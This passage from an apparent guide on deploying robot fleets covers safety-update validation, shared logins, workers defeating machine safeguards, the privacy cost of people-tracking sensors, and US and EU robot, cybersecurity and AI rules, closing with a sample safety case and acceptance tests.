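The depot could leave stop messages unprotected, accept a longer separation distance, or keep the messages off the network. It keeps them on board the robot wherever possible. For any sensor outside the robot, it buys a link whose safety assessment already covers the encryption, and uses the link's worst-case delay in the distance formula. Better brakes would shorten the distance far more than removing security checks would. Doubling the braking in the example would cut the distance by 1.05 metres, although the robot might then throw its load.

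### Fast fixes and slow safety tests

A security fix does nothing until someone installs it, as TechRadar notes of the Universal Robots flaw. But an update can change how a robot stops. If it does, the depot has to revalidate the safety functions by testing whether they still do what the risk assessment assumes. The packers are at risk from an intruder if the depot delays the update, and from an untested robot if it installs the update before testing. The integrator who approves the update may prefer to wait, because it is easier to blame someone for a bad update than for a late one.

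Companies resist reopening a safety assessment. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, tested a way of resizing safety zones at two companies. Both were reluctant to change a safety design that had already passed its acceptance tests, because any change required a new risk assessment. The researchers also cite a German survey in which only 32% of respondents thought it worthwhile to use new data to reassess a cell already in operation. Neither finding is about security updates, but an update that affects safety functions also requires a new risk assessment, and it offers the production manager less in return.

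Separating the safety software from everything else removes much of the conflict. If the safety controller has its own processor, software and settings, and ordinary updates can't change them, then a fix to the planner or a network service doesn't affect the safety functions. Suppose the vendor issues 12 updates a year, a full validation takes three working days and a short check takes two hours. Fully validating every update would take 36 working days a year. If only two updates affect the safety controller and the other ten get the short check, the total falls to about eight and a half days.

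The depot should check the vendor's claim that an update leaves the safety software alone by comparing the software's digital fingerprint before and after. Even if the fingerprint is unchanged, a technician should still trip each scanner, press each stop button and measure the stopping distance with the heaviest load, because ordinary software can change something the safety assessment relied on. For instance, it could make the arm carry boxes higher, which makes the robot more likely to tip over.

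Separation is much harder on a legged robot such as the Unitree G1 EDU that Ding and colleagues used. Its balance software has to keep it upright during a stop, and that software runs on a computer without a safety rating. The researchers could apply established methods to the light curtain and the external controller, but not to the robot's own response. A security fix for such a robot could therefore alter the safe stop, and no published standard yet covers how the owner should retest the stop.

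Network zones give the depot time to test because they make waiting less risky. In the earlier example, an intruder's chance of reaching the robot arms during a 30-day wait is about 4.8% on a flat network and 0.5% with zones.

When a vendor announces a serious flaw, the depot blocks the vulnerable service the same day. It then updates two robots, runs the short check on them and updates the rest within a week. If the fix changes the safety controller, the depot fully validates the two robots before updating the others, which run with the service blocked or stay out of use until the validation is finished.

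### Logins and shared accounts

Suppose a robot gets stuck across a busy aisle and the nearest operator has to spend 20 seconds logging in. After a few shifts like this, the first operator to arrive may log in for everyone. This saves time, but that operator may get the blame for someone else's mistake because the session is in their name.

Almohamade notes that having to log in again is particularly disruptive at a critical point in a task that a person and robot share. For example, an operator steadying a box in the gripper can't let go to type a PIN.

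For control systems that need shared accounts, NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82, 2023) recommends compensating with stronger physical security, personnel checks and auditing. It also advises that login requirements shouldn't delay emergency actions at the machine.

That advice suits a fixed console in a locked control room, where a door record shows who was inside. It suits the depot's tablets less well, because anyone on the floor can pick one up. The depot therefore uses a shared account only for a wall screen that shows where the robots are but can't command them.

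For everything else, the depot tries to remove the reason for sharing, so clearing a jam takes only a badge tap. Remote control and safety settings still require the slower login because people use them less often and a mistake there can do more harm.

An operator who forgets their badge can still use the stop buttons, which don't require one. To move a robot, they can use a spare badge that the depot keeps in a sealed box. The spare gives control of one robot for five minutes at 0.25 metres per second, which is enough to move it 75 metres and clear any aisle. Opening the box alerts the supervisor, who records the operator's name.

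The login records show whether this works. A session that continues after its owner has gone home, or a badge in use at two places at once, probably means that people are sharing logins or badges. The depot asks those people what was slowing them down before considering discipline.

### Safeguards that people defeat

Production staff sometimes tape over a sensor, remove a guard or bypass a door switch with a spare part. Safety engineers call this defeating a safeguard. The person who does it usually saves time, but a colleague who doesn't know about it may get hurt.

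The best-known figures come from Germany. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reported that safety experts thought people had defeated about 37% of protective devices, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. *Machine safety* (2012), by KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standards work, gives the same total and adds that newer machines were also affected on a large scale. "About a third" is therefore slightly low, but these figures are experts' estimates rather than counts.

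*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024 by DGUV, Germany's umbrella body for accident insurance, describes a later German survey.

| | 2006 study | 2020–22 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 940 | 839 |
| Industries | Metalworking | All, with wood and metal the worst affected |
| Share estimated | Protective devices | Machines |
| Defeated temporarily | 23% | 17.2% |
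| Defeated permanently | 14% | 10% |
| Total | 37% | 27.2% |

The two surveys measured different things in different industries, so the lower total doesn't prove that the situation has improved. In wood and metal companies, the later estimate was 39.6% of machines. Still, 57% of respondents believed the problem had declined over the previous ten years, while 18.5% thought it had grown. The organisers recruited respondents through trade fairs, journals and social media, so the sample may also be unrepresentative.

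Both surveys found that people often defeat safeguards when fixing faults or setting up a machine. In the later survey, 63% of respondents named troubleshooting. Someone looking for a fault often needs to watch the machine move, but the guard may block the view or prevent movement while it is open. DGUV warns that a bypass made for a rare task can become permanent because nobody reverses it.

Just over half of the respondents to the later survey said that a superior had known about a defeated safeguard. Where managers tolerated the practice, 36.8% of respondents reported an accident caused by it, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. Tolerance may not explain the whole difference, since workplaces with badly designed machines could have both more tolerant managers and more accidents. EUROGIP, a French organisation that tracks occupational risks in Europe, reports an estimate of about 10,000 injuries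 a year from defeated safeguards, though this figure is only a rough guide to the scale of the problem.

The figures are somewhat encouraging for sites that rely on scanners. About 15% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated devices such as light barriers, compared with 45% for movable guards. DGUV suggests that people find light barriers and similar devices less of a hindrance. But a scanner that keeps stopping a robot unnecessarily could lose that advantage.

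Design can remove much of people's motive for defeating safeguards. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a supplier's guide to the standard for guard switches, explains that designers must reduce this motive. For robots, that could mean a slow mode for finding faults, in which the arm moves only while a technician holds down a switch. More than 70% of respondents to the later survey favoured "intelligent" safeguards, such as cameras that can tell people from machines.

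Himmelsbach and colleagues tested thermal cameras for this purpose and detected people up to four metres away. With such cameras, an arm could keep working when another robot passes and slow down only for people. But clothing and masks hide body heat, and mistaking a person for a machine is far more serious than the reverse. The depot gets part of the benefit more safely by having the fleet server route robots away from working arms, while the scanners still treat every object as a person.

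Employers may also be able to shrink a robot's safety zone without reducing protection. A large zone lets the robot move faster but more passers-by enter it, while a smaller one requires a slower robot or harder braking. Bajrami and colleagues used a camera to record where people walked, then looked for the zone size that wasted the least time. In one cell, they proposed reducing the distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, which still met the separation requirement. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells, too few to show what another site would gain.

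The cheapest remedy at the depot may be to move the walkway a metre from the benches. If each of the 20 robots stops 50 times a day for passers-by and loses ten seconds each time, the fleet loses about 2.8 hours a day, or 23 tasks. Moving the walkway might halve that loss without changing any scanner settings. The depot does this first, then adds the slow fault-finding mode, and considers smaller zones only if the stops continue.

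### Protection and surveillance

A camera that records where people walk can make a robot safer, but it can also let a manager see which workers took long breaks. Workers get some of the protection but bear nearly all the loss of privacy.

A system that detects more about someone's body may be more useful for production. Bricher and Müller's experimental system located individual body parts so that the robot could move faster when only a less vulnerable part was close. This cut task time by up to 15%. Bajrami and colleagues' system tracked each person's skeleton and classified them as working at the cell or passing by. The researchers suggest that later versions could also monitor posture and use eye movements to estimate attention.

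Each addition could have a reasonable purpose. But a worker who agreed to a camera that prevents collisions hasn't necessarily agreed to one that scores their attention, and may not feel free to refuse their employer. Biometric logins raise similar objections.

Privacy concerns can also prevent a site from using a helpful system. Bajrami and colleagues found only two companies willing to take part, and report that uncertainty about data protection made recruitment harder. The researchers suggest processing images on the device without keeping them.

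A robot does not need to know who a person is to stop for them. A laser scanner measures distance without recording a face, and *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* treats the person as a single solid object. Pressure-sensitive floors, thermal cameras and radio sensing can also be used, though each has blind spots. On a pressure-sensitive floor, for example, Himmelsbach and colleagues calculate that one foot of a heavily loaded worker can press as hard as one wheel of a light robot.

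Planning a safety zone doesn't require much personal data either. A camera taking 30 images a second could record 864,000 positions for one person in an eight-hour shift. A map of the 8.19 square metres that Bajrami and colleagues evaluated, divided into ten-centimetre squares, needs only about 820 totals, one for each square. These totals can still identify someone if only one packer works at a bench on the night shift, so the depot combines all shifts before anyone sees the map.

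The depot uses laser scanners to stop its robots, and staff use badges for routine logins. Before it decides on the layout of a new bench, the depot may install a camera for two weeks and then remove it. The camera adds each position to the map and immediately discards the image. Managers may not use the data to assess performance, and the workers' representatives can inspect the settings.

The checks on operators' behaviour at the consoles are harder to justify because they depend on identifying a person. The depot keeps the readings only until the control session ends. Anyone who objects can tap a badge at regular intervals instead, which takes a few seconds and protects the session less well if someone steals the badge.

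### Counting the bypass

When a safeguard is so inconvenient that people will predictably bypass it, the risk assessment should include the bypass. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* says that if people have a strong incentive to defeat a machine's safeguards, companies should treat the machine as unsafe and not operate it. DGUV also offers a web tool, MaSeM, for rating that incentive.

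The expected harm is a weighted average:

expected harm = (share who use the safeguard × harm with it) + (share who bypass it × harm without it)

Suppose the depot is choosing how operators should clear small jams in a gripper. Clearing 10,000 jams without protection would cause ten injuries. Locking off the power and restarting the robot takes four minutes, while a switch that puts the arm into a monitored stop takes ten seconds. All the rates are invented.

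| Method | Injuries per 10,000 jams if everyone uses it | Share who bypass it | Expected injuries per 10,000 jams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock off the power | 0.1 | 30% | 3.1 |
| Monitored stop | 0.5 | 2% | 0.7 |

Locking off the power would be five times safer than the monitored stop if every operator did it, but so many bypass it here that it leads to more than four times as many injuries. It would be the better choice only if fewer than about 6% of operators bypassed it. The depot therefore uses the monitored stop for small jams, if the rules that apply to the site allow it. Repairs and any work inside the racks still require locking off the power, because they take long enough that four minutes makes little difference and an unexpected movement could kill someone.

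The bypass rate is the hardest number to get, because people may not admit to breaking a rule. The depot watches how people do the job, asks them anonymously what gets in their way, and checks the records for restarts that came too soon. If it still has no good estimate, it tries several rates and sees whether the decision changes.

The same calculation applies to security. A strict login that half the shift avoids by sharing a session may protect the robots less than a badge that everyone uses. But a high bypass rate doesn't always justify a weaker measure. If a bypass could kill someone and no convenient safeguard is good enough, the depot has to change the layout so that people can't reach the hazard, or stop doing the task.

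The depot can prevent someone in a hurry from skipping the safety check on a moved bench. After anyone moves a bench on the map, the fleet server sends that bench no work until a robot has completed the slow approach and the scanner has confirmed that nobody was nearby.

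## Showing that a deployment meets the standards and laws

The fleet server enforces the slow approach and records it, so the depot can prove to an inspector that no robot served a moved bench without approaching it slowly. The inspector would also want to know which standards and laws the whole deployment meets. Which ones apply depends on the country, what the robots do, and whether the depot is acting as an employer, an integrator or, in some cases, a manufacturer.

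### What ISO 10218 covers

Part 1 of the standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), treats the robot as an incomplete machine, while ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished application. A Part 1 certificate therefore doesn't show that a robot arm is safe at packing bench 3.

The 2025 edition classifies robots by their design alone, putting very weak ones in Class I and all others in Class II. Taczała, a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric, gives the Class I limits as a mass of 10 kilograms, a force of 50 newtons and a speed of 250 millimetres a second. The depot's arms lift loads of 12 kilograms, which takes about 118 newtons, so they belong in Class II.

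The standard also sets how reliable each safety function should be, on a scale of performance levels from a (lowest) to e (highest). The 2011 edition generally required level d. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the new edition gives each function its own default, such as level d for a protective stop and c for an emergency stop. A designer can choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment.

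Level d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average, and level c means less than three. The depot's 20 robots together run for 175,200 hours a year, so protective stops that barely reached level d would fail about once every six years somewhere in the fleet. Emergency stops that barely reached level c would fail about once every two years. A failure hurts someone only if they need the stop before staff find the fault. These rates cover equipment faults but not failures caused by intruders.

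Part 2 took its contact limits from ISO/TS 15066. The limits for a hand clamped against a bench differ from those for an arm that the robot pushes aside. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, and force limits for broad or padded surfaces.

The new cybersecurity requirements in Part 1 apply only as far as they affect robot safety. They cover an unprotected force setting but not a stolen stock list, so the depot still needs the IEC 62443 zones for other security risks.

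### What public bodies can use instead

Both parts exclude law enforcement, military and healthcare uses, as well as service robots that the public can approach. ISO counts warehousing as an industrial environment, so both parts cover the state-owned depot. They might not cover a military depot moving the same water filters, although that depot could choose to apply the requirements.

ISO 10218 covers the arm on top of the robot but not the risks of the robot driving around, so it doesn't apply to a collision at the depot's blind corner. ANSI, the US standards institute, sells a package for industrial mobile robots that adds separate standards for the vehicle.

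| Use | More suitable documents |
|---|---|
| Arm on a mobile base in a warehouse | ISO 10218 for the arm, with ISO 3691-4 or ANSI/RIA R15.08-1 for the vehicle |
| Robot greeting visitors in a town hall | ISO 13482 for service robots, or UL 3300 |
| Robot that treats patients | The IEC 60601 series for medical electrical equipment |
| Police robot | ASTM's test methods for response robots, with the agency's own risk assessment |
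| US military robot | MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety method |

The police entry is the weakest because ASTM's methods mainly measure how well a robot climbs, sees and handles objects, and don't establish that bystanders are safe. ISO 12100, the general method for assessing machine risks, can help evaluate the danger to bystanders.

### The position in the United States

ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 is the US adoption of ISO 10218, according to A3, the trade association that publishes it. The complete standard came out on 29 October 2025. Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard* explains that A3 developed the third part for users of robot cells because ISO standards don't address them. Part 3 is the closest fit for the depot's everyday role, but Part 2 applies whenever depot staff change a gripper or layout.

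The R15.06 standard is voluntary. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules for guarding machines and locking off power, and on employers' "general duty" to protect workers from recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure them. A published standard can help show that an industry recognises a hazard, so ignoring R15.06 is still risky.

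OSHA's lockout rule exempts minor servicing that is routine, repetitive and integral to production, if another measure protects the worker effectively. Clearing small jams under the depot's monitored stop may qualify, but repairs inside the racks would not.

Federal OSHA doesn't cover employees of state and local governments, but roughly half the states run federally approved plans that do. In the other states, a packer at a state depot may have less legal protection than one doing the same job for a private company, unless another state law provides it. The depot therefore follows OSHA's rules whether or not they bind it.

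Federal agencies must also follow the White House budget office's 2025 memorandum M-25-21, which requires them to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. AI that moves heavy machines among workers could well qualify as high-impact. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers AI purchasing. Agencies should check for later versions and waivers. Neither memorandum certifies a robot or applies to a state depot. The FCC order, by contrast, limits what vendors can sell to any US buyer.

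No general federal rule sets a maximum number of robots per supervisor or requires a warehouse to retest an AI planner after an update. The depot can fill such gaps by writing the standards, tests and notice periods it expects into its purchase contract. The vendor then has a legal duty to the depot to meet them, although a regulator can't enforce that duty.

### The European rules

EU law doesn't bind a depot in a US state, but it does bind companies that sell robots in the EU, and they may sell the same models in both places. Suppose a second depot, in an EU country, uses the same models.

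The Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under the Annex III section on protection against corruption, connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard. Manufacturers must identify the software and data that are critical to safety and protect them from accidental or deliberate changes. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to that software or its settings. At the depot, that should mean protecting the slow zone at the blind corner and recording any attempt to remove it.

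Manufacturers usually show that they meet EU machinery law by following a harmonised standard, one the European Commission has officially listed. Following it creates a legal presumption that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission listed the new ISO 10218 on 7 September 2026, but under the old Directive, which had 135 days left. The European edition of Part 1 also maps its clauses to the Directive, so a buyer should check whether the Commission has listed the standard under the Regulation too. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones are available.

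The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including most connected robots. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, even for products they sold earlier. From 11 December 2027, new products must also have secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws. Manufacturers must provide security updates for at least five years, unless they expect the product to be in use for less time.

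The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI have changed the most. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as managing workers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the regulation, most of those duties will not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A Northern Ireland Assembly paper lists the subjects these requirements must reflect, including risk management, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

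It isn't clear whether these requirements will cover the depot's AI planner. A camera model that detects people and stops the robot has a safety purpose, but the planner's purpose is automation, which the regulation's introduction says is not in itself a safety function. However, the legal definition of a safety component also includes components whose failure endangers people, which arguably covers a planner that could park a robot across a fire exit. High-risk status also depends on whether the product needs an outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires one for machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions, and lawyers could disagree about whether that includes a model that stops learning before sale.

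| Law | Applies from | Maker | Integrator | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Assesses the robot and declares that it conforms | Does the same for the finished machine | Takes on the maker's duties if it substantially modifies the machine |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 for reporting; 11 December 2027 for the rest | Secures, updates and reports on the product | Has the maker's duties if it sells the product under its own name | Has no direct duties as an ordinary user |
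| AI requirements for machinery | By 2 August 2028 | Meets them if its AI is high-risk | Meets them for high-risk AI it builds into a machine | Depends on the final text |
| AI Act, managing workers | 2 December 2027 | Meets the duties of a provider | Meets them if it supplies the system | Oversees the system and informs workers |
| EU workplace directives, through national law | Already in force | None | None | Assesses risks, provides suitable equipment and trains staff |

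If the second depot used AI to score its packers' performance, the row on managing workers would apply. A system already in use by December 2027 is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. An EU army depot could therefore have no AI-specific rules except its own. No published standard yet covers industrial robots that actively keep their balance.

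### Incident reporting deadlines

| Event | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-related death in the US | Employer | OSHA or the state agency | 8 hours |
| Hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye in the US | Employer | OSHA or the state agency | 24 hours |
| Cyber incident affecting protected defence information in the US | Defence contractor | The Pentagon | 72 hours |
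| Flaw that attackers are exploiting, EU | Manufacturer | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix |
| Severe incident affecting a product's security, EU | Manufacturer | National response team and ENISA | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| Significant incident at an organisation covered by the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, EU | The organisation | National response team or authority | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report a month later |
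| Serious incident with high-risk AI, EU | Provider | National market regulator | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

The deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents come from Article 73 of the AI Act. They don't yet apply directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission still has to write the corresponding rule. US state agencies can set stricter deadlines than OSHA's, and each EU country has its own rules for reporting workplace injuries.

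Most of these periods start when the organisation learns of the event. If a packer trapped by robot 7 is admitted to hospital at 16:00 and the depot learns of it immediately, the depot has until 16:00 the next day to report. The investigators may not yet know whether the cause was a map error or an intruder, so the depot gives the known facts in its first report and states what is still uncertain. The depot also tells the vendor straight away, because the manufacturer must know about an exploited flaw before it can report it.

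### A short safety case for the depot

A safety case states a claim, gives an argument for it and cites the evidence. It shows how certificates, test results and legal declarations relate to each other, which those documents don't show on their own. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, is built around a safety case.

The depot's main claim is limited to its current layout, loads and software. It states that the 20 robots can work among trained staff with no hazard scoring above 5 on the depot's scale, and that managers have separately reviewed every hazard that could kill. Four smaller claims support it:

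| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot stops before it hits someone it can detect | The safety controller enforces the separation distance whatever the planner commands | Controller's certificate; measured stopping distances | Worn brakes or a heavier load |
| Robots take the blind corner slowly | The limit is in the safety controller, and only a technician at the robot can change it | Settings records; timed passes | Someone moves a rack and creates another blind corner |
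| Harmful plans don't reach the robots | Fixed rules check each plan, and a person reviews unclear ones | Tests with forbidden plans; reviewers' results on planted ones | Hazards that no rule covers |
| Only an authorized party can command a robot | Certificates, logins and control sessions exclude everyone else | Refused connections and takeovers | Shared badges and undiscovered flaws |

The last column is there because people who write safety cases tend to look for evidence that they are right. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the document had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe. Someone outside the depot's project team should therefore try to disprove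 each claim.

The acceptance tests supply part of the evidence:

| Test | Pass criterion | Repeat after a change to |
|---|---|---|
| A robot connects with an expired certificate | The fleet server gives it no job in 10 attempts, and its stop button still works | Certificate system, fleet server or clocks |
| A second operator tries to take control | The robot rejects all 20 attempts, the first operator keeps control, and the log names both | Consoles, logins or session software |
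| The planner submits a forbidden plan | The checker refuses all 60 forbidden plans and accepts at least 297 of 300 ordinary ones | Planner, rules, map or types of load |
| A robot loses its connection at 1.5 metres a second | It stops within 1.9 metres in all 20 runs | Radio network, timeout, brakes or load |
| A padded dummy enters the work area at walking speed | The robot is at rest before the dummy reaches it in all 60 runs | Scanners, speeds, brakes, gripper or layout |
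| The dummy appears 80 centimetres ahead at the blind corner | The robot stops within 25 centimetres in all 60 runs | Racks, speed limit, scanners or brakes |

The lost-connection test assumes a timeout of half a second. The depot runs the tests with the heaviest permitted load. It repeats all of them once a year and any relevant test after an accident or near miss. If a robot fails a run, it stays out of service until staff find the cause, and the count for that test starts again from zero. The failed run stays in the record.

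Sixty successes rule out only failure rates above about 5%. Demonstrating performance level d by testing alone would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 17 years of running the whole fleet, so the depot relies on the safety controller's certificate as evidence of that level. But the certificate can't show that a technician entered the correct speed limit for the corner.

### What a certificate doesn't show after an update

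A certificate describes a design as someone examined it on a particular date. If the vendor updates the AI planner every month, a three-year certificate could still be valid after 36 updates that no certifier has tested. A machine sold in the EU may carry the CE mark without any outside test, because manufacturers can assess many kinds of machine themselves.

An update may not require a new legal assessment either. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change is a substantial modification only if the manufacturer didn't plan for it and it affects safety enough to need certain new protective measures. A planned update could therefore change how a robot stacks glass jars without counting as a substantial modification. Under the AI Act's transitional rules, a significant design change ends an older high-risk system's exemption, but the provider is usually the first to judge whether a change is significant.

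Requiring a new certificate for every update would delay security fixes, and the safety controller does not need one if the update does not change it. But the controller's certificate does not show whether the planner recognises a dangerous load, so the planner needs new tests for that.

An AI planner that runs in the vendor's cloud is a particular problem because the vendor could replace the model overnight without changing anything on the robot. The depot's contract therefore requires 30 days' notice of a new model and lets the depot keep the old one during that time. Urgent security fixes can come sooner, but operators then approve every plan until testing is complete. The fleet server rejects plans from any version not listed in the safety case. Before adding a version, the depot repeats the forbidden-plan test with some new examples, in case the developer has tuned the model to the old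 ones, and then tries the version on two robots.
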